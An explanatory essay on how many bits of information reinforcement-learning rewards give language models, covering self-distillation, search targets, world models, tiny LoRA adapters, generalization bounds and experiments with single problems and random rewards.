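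Copying a better-informed teacher can fail. Suppose the lock's code changes in every episode, and the agent can press a button to see the next digit before choosing it. A teacher that already knows the code has no reason to press the button, so a student that copies the teacher stops pressing it and has to guess. The student then opens the lock once in 1,024 attempts, although it could have opened it every time by pressing the button.

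Kim and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. They fine-tuned a model on 800 correct responses it had written while seeing the solution, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 55% to 20%. When they used 800 correct responses written without the solution, the score fell only to 51%. They also penalised ten words that express doubt during GRPO, which again shortened the responses and lowered performance, though less than SDPO did. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which models were trained on their own reasoning without expressions of doubt. One model's AIME 2024 score fell from 50% to 30%, or from 15 to 9 of the 30 problems.

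These results seem to contradict those of Hübotter and colleagues, who regarded much of this hesitation as filler. One of their GRPO models wrote "Wait" 25 times in one response and still got the answer wrong. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the problems were. The chemistry questions in the SDPO experiments came in only six types, and the programming experiment used the same 131 problems for training and evaluation, although some of the tests were hidden during training. When Kim and colleagues trained on 128 maths problems or fewer, SDPO learned quickly and wrote much shorter responses. With 512 problems, it fell behind GRPO even on the training problems. Expressing doubt seems to help with new problems but to be unnecessary for familiar ones.

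The two groups also disagree about whether the self-teacher should change during training. Hübotter and colleagues got slightly better results when it slowly followed the student. In Kim and colleagues' maths experiments, this made the damage worse, because following an increasingly confident student made the teacher even more confident.

### Subtracting the style

*RLCSD* (Pan, Tao and colleagues, 2026) measured how strong a self-teacher's signal is on different kinds of token when the teacher can see a correct solution. It compared *task tokens*, such as numbers and mathematical symbols, with *style tokens*, such as "Wait", "Therefore" and line breaks. The average size of the signal was 0.263 on style tokens and 0.083 on task tokens, so style tokens would account for about half the total signal even if task tokens were three times as common.

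These figures measure the strength of the signal, not how many bits it contains. The experiments on doubt also suggest that "Wait" is not purely a matter of style. But a strong training signal on such words can clearly do harm. Four earlier self-distillation methods, including SDPO, all scored below GRPO on the average of three maths tests for each of the four models that Pan and colleagues trained.

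Their remedy is to score each response twice, once with a correct solution in the prompt and once with wrong ones, which the prompt also presents as correct. Both kinds of solution make the model write more briefly and confidently, so subtracting one score from the other removes much of that effect. The difference changes the size of each token's GRPO advantage but not its sign, so the final reward still determines whether a response becomes more or less likely.

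RLCSD beat GRPO by 0.1 to 1.4 points on the maths tests and by 3.3 to 7.4 points on logic puzzles. Removing the subtraction lowered RLCSD's maths score with a 4-billion-parameter model from 78.4% to 74.8%, below GRPO's 77.0%.

### Search as a teacher

AlphaZero's teacher is a search through possible continuations of the game. In each position, its network gives a probability $p(a)$ for every move $a$ and an estimate $v$ of the final result. The program then explores hundreds of continuations, spending more time on promising moves. The share of the search that went to each move becomes a new set of probabilities, $\pi(a)$. Apart from a small penalty on large parameters, training minimises

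$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)$$

where $z$ is the actual result of the game. The first term trains the critic on the result, and the second trains the policy to match the search.

A chess game can end in three ways, so its result carries at most 1.6 bits. An 80-move game also provides 80 search targets, which are the move probabilities that the network is trained to match. Suppose the network gives the best move a probability of 10%, and the search raises this to 70% without changing the relative chances of the other moves. The divergence between the two sets of probabilities is about 1.5 bits, so 80 such targets would provide about 120 bits. This number falls towards zero as the network comes to agree with the search.

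The targets come from computation rather than new evidence, which is why AlphaZero learned almost nothing by Shannon's measure. The method also needs rules or a model to predict what each move leads to. An agent can't search ahead on the lock, because it can't tell which code will work without trying it.

The search can play far better than the network it trains. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), David Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. By the rating formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. These ratings don't show how much faster the network learned by training on the search. Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber compared training methods more directly and found that their similar method, *expert iteration*, trained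 a better network for the board game Hex than REINFORCE did.

Hübotter and colleagues note that majority voting can play the same role for language models. The model answers a question many times and trains on its most common answer. Tree search has been harder to apply to language models. The DeepSeek-R1 paper reports that its attempt was unsuccessful because text has far more possible continuations than a board game and a good critic is hard to train.

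### Learning to predict what happens

An agent's observations can contain much more information than its reward. Suppose the lock clicks after each correct digit but still gives a reward only when it opens. An agent that learns to predict the clicks gets 10 bits from its first attempt. If it knows that ten clicks open the lock, it can open it on the second. A policy gradient that uses only the final reward would still get 0.011 bits, unless the clicks influenced the agent's later choices.

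A *world model* is a network that learns to predict what the agent will observe after each action. The agent can use it to plan or to practise in imagined episodes. The information comes from real observations, and imagined episodes only help the agent make more use of it. Danijar Hafner and colleagues used a world model in DreamerV3, the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human examples. They found that its performance depended mostly on learning to predict observations, and less on learning to predict rewards and returns.

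An agent can also benefit from prediction without planning. With *auxiliary tasks*, the network that chooses actions also trains on other goals, such as predicting the next reward or learning which actions change the picture on the screen. It learns to recognise features that the policy may need later. In *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (2016), Max Jaderberg and colleagues reported that auxiliary tasks made agents learn about ten times faster, on average, in a set of three-dimensional mazes.

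Most of what an agent observes may be useless, like the noisy television screen that distracted a curiosity-driven agent. An uncompressed 64-by-64-pixel colour image takes up 98,304 bits, nearly all of them predictable or irrelevant to the task.

### Treating a failure as a success at something else

*Hindsight relabelling* uses observations to create new rewards. The agent's policy takes a goal as an input. If the agent is given one place as its goal but ends up in another, training also treats the episode as a successful attempt to reach the second place. The agent can calculate the new reward from where it ended up and the rule for what counts as reaching a goal, so the extra information it gets from the episode is about what its actions do.

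*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz et al., 2017) demonstrated this on a task that resembles the lock. The agent sees a row of binary digits and a target row, and each action flips one digit. Without relabelling, the agent learned the task only for rows of up to 13 digits, but with relabelling it easily learned it for rows of 50, which have about a million billion possible settings.

Relabelling would not help an agent open the lock. The agent can treat a wrong code as a success at entering that code, but it already knows how to enter codes, and relabelling adds no information about which code is right. Relabelling works when the agent knows the goal but not how to reach it.

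A language model can learn from an attempt by treating its result as the goal. For example, a program that sorts a list in the wrong order is a correct answer to a request for that order. Hübotter and colleagues describe related methods that train a model to write responses that get a given kind of feedback, then ask it for responses that get positive feedback. These methods let the model learn from failures, but they don't identify which tokens caused a failure, which SDPO tries to do.

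## Does counting bits predict what happens in training?

Counting bits correctly predicts that a model can learn from terminal rewards by changing very few parameters, but not how much the model will improve, because that depends heavily on what it could almost do before training.

Counting bits predicts that reinforcement learning should need fewer trainable parameters than supervised training. If each episode supplies at most one bit, a training run with 100,000 episodes supplies at most 100,000 bits, which a small number of parameters should be able to store. Supervised training gets information from every token, so it should have more to store.

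### Rank-1 adapters

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a model's weights and trains only a small add-on, the adapter. It replaces each weight matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns, $A$ has only $r$ rows and $\gamma$ is a constant. The number $r$ is the rank. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning changes 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-1 adapter has only 8,192.

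Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of maths problems, using full fine-tuning and adapters of different ranks. Rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, to within the noise. In a larger experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base, the learning curves were nearly identical at every rank. The models learned to backtrack and check their work with both methods.

On one of the two sets, the Llama model wrote 32 responses to each of about 10,000 problems, so the rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits. The rank-1 adapter has 3 million parameters. Earlier research found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter could store about 6 million bits, about 19 times as many as the rewards could supply.

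In supervised training, by contrast, low-rank adapters ran out of capacity. They kept up with full fine-tuning at first but then fell behind, and those with lower rank fell behind sooner. Memorising ordinary text takes about 1 bit per token, so about 6 million tokens would fill the rank-1 adapter.

This contrast supports the theory, but the reinforcement learning result is a weak test by itself. The rank 1 adapter had so much spare capacity that it would also have been enough if each episode had supplied 18 bits. Where the adapters were attached also mattered. Adapters attached only to the attention layers, which move information between tokens, learned less well than adapters attached only to the other main layers, even in reinforcement learning, where the rewards supplied far too little information to fill the adapters.

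The same calculation suggests that adapters could work at a much larger scale. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early version of DeepSeek-R1, trained for 10,400 steps of 512 episodes, or 5.3 million episodes. At one bit per episode, even the rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B could store that much information, and DeepSeek's model is far larger. Thinking Machines predict that training an adapter would reproduce DeepSeek's results, but they did not test this.

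### Thirteen parameters

Morris and colleagues ran a stricter test by making the adapter far smaller than the number of bits available. Their method, TinyLoRA, builds every update from fixed random matrices and the main directions of the frozen weights. Training adjusts only how much of each random matrix to use. Layers can share these amounts, so a single trained number can control the whole update.

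They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school maths problems, with four responses per problem on each of three passes, for a total of 90,000 episodes. The smallest adapter they highlight has 13 parameters of 16 bits each, or 208 bits. The final update therefore can't contain more than 208 of the 90,000 bits that the rewards might have supplied, about one for every 430 episodes. The model still scored 91% with this adapter, and it scored 95% with a 120-parameter one.

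Supervised training with the same two adapter sizes reached only 83% and 84%, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues think this is because the supervised model also has to store the irrelevant details of each worked solution. They acknowledge that the results might be different if the model were trained on its own responses, instead of on solutions it had not written.

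How much the model improved is also unclear, because the paper reports the model's score before training as 76% in this comparison but as 88.2% in a table of other results. The gain from 13 parameters was therefore either 15 points or about 3, and supervised training either raised the score by 7 points or lowered it by 5.

Results from training on harder problems are easier to interpret. The table gives average accuracy on six maths tests.

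| Model | Untrained | 13 or 16 parameters | 196 or 252 parameters | All parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 37.1 | 45.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 55.2 |

Thirteen parameters gave the larger model about two-thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning, while 16 parameters gave the smaller one less than a third. (Morris and colleagues took the first and last columns from another paper, so small differences may not mean much.) If the number of bits in the rewards determined how many parameters a model needs, the larger model would not need fewer. It probably needs fewer because it has more useful behaviour that a small update can bring out.

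Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems.

### What a kilobyte can guarantee

A small update also makes it possible to prove that a model has learned something general. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) starts from the fact that few updates have a short description.

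Suppose someone fixes a model in advance and tests it on $m$ random prompts. The chance that its score exceeds its true accuracy by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-2mt^2}$. Training instead picks the model after seeing the prompts, so it might pick one that was merely lucky. But if the update takes $C$ bits to write down, there are at most $2^C$ updates to choose from. The chance that any of them is that lucky is at most $2^C e^{-2mt^2}$. Setting this equal to a small probability $\delta$ gives

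$$t=\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the model's true accuracy is at most $t$ below its score on the training prompts. The full theorem adds small terms because updates can differ in length and a model's responses to the same prompt vary.

With 456,285 maths prompts and a 5% chance of error, limiting $t$ to 10 percentage points allows about 13,000 bits, or 1.6 kilobytes. A million parameters at 2.3 bits each would push $t$ above 100 points, so the theorem would give no guarantee. The investment firm Bridgewater AIA Labs partly funded the work, and its post about it, *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), puts the target at a few kilobytes, over 500 times smaller than a rank-1 adapter.

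Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a rank-64 adapter for Qwen3.5-4B. They then used on-policy distillation to transfer what it had learned to a TinyLoRA adapter, and rounded each parameter of the small adapter to one of five values. They did this separately for maths, programming, general knowledge and database queries.

The compressed models kept 84 to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the compressed models' measured accuracy, but 9 to 51 points above the base model's. The guarantee applies only to new prompts of the same kind as the training prompts.

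In the three domains other than database queries, uncertainty about new prompts lowered the guarantee by 7 to 8 points. By the formula, the updates in these domains took up roughly 6,000 to 9,000 bits, or about a kilobyte. Each teacher trained on 102,400 episodes, so most of what it learned could be described in less than a tenth of the bits its rewards could have supplied.

Training the small adapter directly with reinforcement learning gave guarantees about 15% lower on average than distillation. Distillation worked better with the same adapter even though a teacher's scores contain far more bits than terminal rewards. An adapter therefore needs to store only the change in the model's behaviour, not every bit that training supplies.

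### Does a denser reward need a larger adapter?

The one-bit limit is an upper bound on the information in an update, and an update may contain less. Denser rewards therefore don't necessarily need larger adapters. Gernitis expected that they would, and set out to test this in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 course report from Stanford.

Gernitis trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on maths problems with three kinds of reward: a check of the final answer, a process reward for each step, and a distillation score for each token from an 8-billion-parameter teacher. He used ranks from 1 to 256 as well as full fine-tuning, and ran every combination three times, for 54 runs in total. Each run had 100 training steps of 16 episodes, or 1,600 episodes. The table gives accuracy on new problems, which was about 37.5% before training.

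| Reward | Number of scores in a run | Rank 1 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 1,600 | 55.0% | 55.3% |
| Each step (best point in the run) | 32,000 if responses average 20 steps | 46.7% | 48.3% |
| Each token | At most 2.5 million | 42.7% | 42.0% |

Rank 1 did about as well as full fine-tuning with every reward, and Gernitis concludes that the capacity prediction is false. But his runs were too short to test it. The dimensions of the model's weight matrices imply that its rank-1 adapter has about 1.1 million parameters, so at 2 bits per parameter it can store about 2.2 million bits. The 1,600 final-answer rewards could fill less than a thousandth of that. At 16 bits per training step, filling the adapter would take more than 130,000 steps, and his runs lasted 100.

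The process rewards would fill about 1.5% of the adapter's capacity if each of 20 steps per response supplied a full bit. Only distillation could have come close to filling it. Even if every response had reached the limit of 1,536 tokens from the start, each token's score would have had to supply 0.9 bits of new information to fill the adapter. That is unlikely, because a teacher and a student agree on most tokens and a teacher's preferences become predictable.

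The experiment would therefore almost certainly have had the same outcome whether or not denser rewards require more parameters. A better test would use adapters with only a few dozen parameters, so that even the information from terminal rewards could fill their capacity.

The measurements were also too coarse to detect small effects. With 100 test problems, chance can shift a score by about 5 points. Gernitis writes that every adapter scored within the range of full fine-tuning, but the rank-4 adapter with final-answer rewards scored only 46.7%. This was probably due to chance, since the smaller rank-1 adapter scored 55.0%.

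In these results, the number of bits predicted improvement poorly. The reward with the most scores produced the smallest gain, about 5 points, while the reward with the fewest produced a gain of about 15. Distillation trains the student to resemble its teacher, which wrote about 3,200 tokens per response, more than twice the student's limit. A longer run might have narrowed the gap.

### The collapse of the process reward

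With process rewards, accuracy peaked between steps 20 and 40, then fell to zero by about step 80. This happened at every rank and with full fine-tuning, so adapter size was not the cause. By the end, the model filled all 1,536 tokens with reasoning and never gave a final answer.

The rewards came from a Math-Shepherd scorer, which rated whether each line looked correct without access to the right answer. Gernitis counted every new line as a step and gave each token the sum of the scores that followed it, so long responses could produce very large advantages. The standard deviation of the advantages peaked at 9, compared with about 1 for distillation and 0.6 for final-answer rewards.

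The large updates seem to have come first. On average, the advantages peaked at step 28, while responses were still fairly short. Responses reached the token limit around step 70, and accuracy collapsed around step 79. Gernitis infers that the large updates pushed the model towards writing endless steps. He did not test whether limiting the size of the updates would prevent the collapse.

With distillation, responses also grew to the token limit, but they still included answers. Each token's advantage used only that token's score, so extra tokens did not add up to a larger update, and the teacher's long responses normally ended with an answer. Training was therefore stable with the most scores, even though it collapsed with an intermediate number.

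### Why does reinforcement learning work so quickly?

Language models can make clear gains in as few as ten steps of reinforcement learning, which is puzzling if terminal rewards supply so few bits. Even with 512 episodes per step, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, ten steps supply at most 5,120 bits, less than a kilobyte.

One explanation is that the bits are few but all concern the task, unlike most of what a model learns from predicting every token. On this view, pre-training slightly improves a huge number of skills, while reinforcement learning uses all its bits to improve one.

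Gernitis's distillation result fits this explanation, because a great many bits about the teacher's habits helped less than 1,600 bits about right answers. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, though, dense scores from a teacher worked better than terminal rewards. Their teacher had already learned the task from rewards, so its scores were probably more relevant to it.

Relevance can explain why a bit from a reward is worth more than a bit from ordinary text, but not why so few are enough. A network that had never seen language would not learn to solve equations from 5,120 bits, even if all of them were perfectly relevant. Agents that learned Atari games from scratch also needed so many episodes because they had no earlier training to build on.

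The other common explanation is that the model already has the abilities and training only makes it use them. Suppose a model has 1,024 ways of approaching maths problems, and one works much better than the rest. Identifying that one takes 10 bits, as many as the code of the lock, but using it improves the answers to every problem. Morris and colleagues similarly suggest for their 13 parameters that the knowledge may already be in the model, so that only its style has to change, for example towards longer answers.

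Either or both of these explanations could be true of a given training run. Researchers can tell them apart by removing almost all the relevant information from the rewards and seeing whether the model still improves.

### Training on one problem

Yiping Wang and colleagues showed in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) that, in some settings, a model can learn to reason better by training on a single problem.

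If a problem has only one right answer, all the rewards for it can't carry more information than that answer. Suppose the model gets it right once in eight attempts. The first success then reveals the answer, which provides 3 bits of information. The model could then grade its own attempts by comparing them with the answer, so later rewards add no information about the reward function.

Training can still improve the model after that. Each new response tries a way of reasoning, and the updates reinforce the ways that reach the known answer more often. The improvement comes from computation, as it does when AlphaZero gets better at a game whose rules it was given.

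In *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), training on one carefully chosen maths problem also improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology. An artificial problem that combined several subjects worked better than any single natural one. The paper also reports better results from one problem than from larger datasets. The answer to a maths problem contains no chemistry, so the model must already have had most of what it needed to answer the chemistry questions.

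Some of the information may have come from the researchers' choice of problem. Choosing the best of 1,000 problems by testing each one would add at most 10 bits about what helps the model, which is still very little.

### Random rewards

Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that random rewards, which contain no information about right answers, could improve a language model. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic grading, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

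A plain policy gradient can't explain a consistent gain from rewards unrelated to the response. With such rewards, the average update is zero because it equals the average reward times the average score vector, and the average score vector is zero. The gain has to come from another part of the training method or from how random changes affect the model.

Shao and colleagues point to the limit that GRPO places on each update. If a token's probability can rise by at most 20% of its old value, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. A token at 90% never reaches the limit, because a 20% rise would take it past 100%. Random updates could therefore favour whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in a code-like style, which happens to work well on these problems.

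Other researchers doubt that this effect is large enough. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the limit mainly changes how varied the model's responses are, without extracting any useful signal from the rewards. It also warns that Qwen's maths models are very sensitive to prompt wording. A model may therefore score badly before training just because the prompt doesn't suit it.

Another possible explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the remaining text for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a set of new problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random or wrong rewards make Qwen models retrieve memorised answers instead of reasoning.

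The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent test, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. These results weaken some of the evidence on small adapters, because Morris and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models on old maths tests. Thinking Machines chose Llama for their main experiments because Qwen's pre-training included data that improves its maths, and that data makes it harder to tell what the model learned from the rewards.

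### The same rewards with different models

Memorised tests can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues also got gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems (*Probe with Participation Trophies*, 2026). They used checkpoints of OLMo-2, copies of the model saved at different points in its original training.

Early checkpoints hardly improved even with correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards but not much with random ones. Some runs with random rewards also produced large gains after the model had begun *mid-training*, a later phase that uses selected high-quality text.

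Two of the checkpoints each solved 3.5% of the problems before training, so a reward carried about 0.22 bits for either one. Counting bits would not have predicted that training with correct rewards would raise one to 8.5% in its best run and the other to 55%.

Mao and colleagues also gave the same responses with the same random rewards to two checkpoints, one from the end of pre-training and one from shortly after the start of mid-training. They repeated each combination 16 times.

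| Checkpoint that wrote the responses | Checkpoint in training | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same data, so the quality of the responses can't explain the whole difference. But the best results exaggerate the gains. In the second row, one run gained 66.5 points and the other 15 gained about 0.4 on average. In the last row, the 15 runs other than the best gained about 12 points on average, so the improvement there did not depend on one lucky run.

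Picking the best run also adds information about right answers, because someone has to grade the runs to find it. Choosing one of 16 adds up to 4 bits. So in the second row, 4 bits were enough to find an update that took the model from 13.5% to 80%. This is strong evidence that the model could already do the arithmetic and needed only a little information to do it reliably.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the problems with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The instruction contains no answers, but it makes the model produce behaviour that random updates can strengthen.

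### When there is nothing to bring out

Counting bits predicts learning much better when the model starts with no relevant ability. The blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* describes training small networks from scratch to produce one hidden number between 1 and $N$, so the networks started with no information about the number.

| Possible numbers | Episodes when shown the number | Episodes with a pass-or-fail reward |
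|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 19 |
| 100 | 2 | 129 |
| 500 | 2 | 599 |

With 100 numbers to choose from, the right answer carries 6.6 bits. The post's author correctly predicts that finding it with a pass-or-fail reward takes about 100 guesses. To explain why supervised learning is so much faster, the author gives it a 6.6-fold advantage per episode, which compounds over training. A simpler explanation is that the network guesses right only about 1% of the time at first, so a reward carries 0.08 bits instead of a full bit. That makes the advantage per episode about 80-fold. Supervised learning was about 65 times as fast.

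The author also tried a reward that increased as the guess got closer to the hidden number. This reward contains more information than pass or fail, but the network needed about 7,000 episodes to find the hidden number among ten possibilities. With 100 or more possibilities, it still had not found the number after 10,000 episodes. The author thinks the network converged on guesses that earned partial credit for being close.
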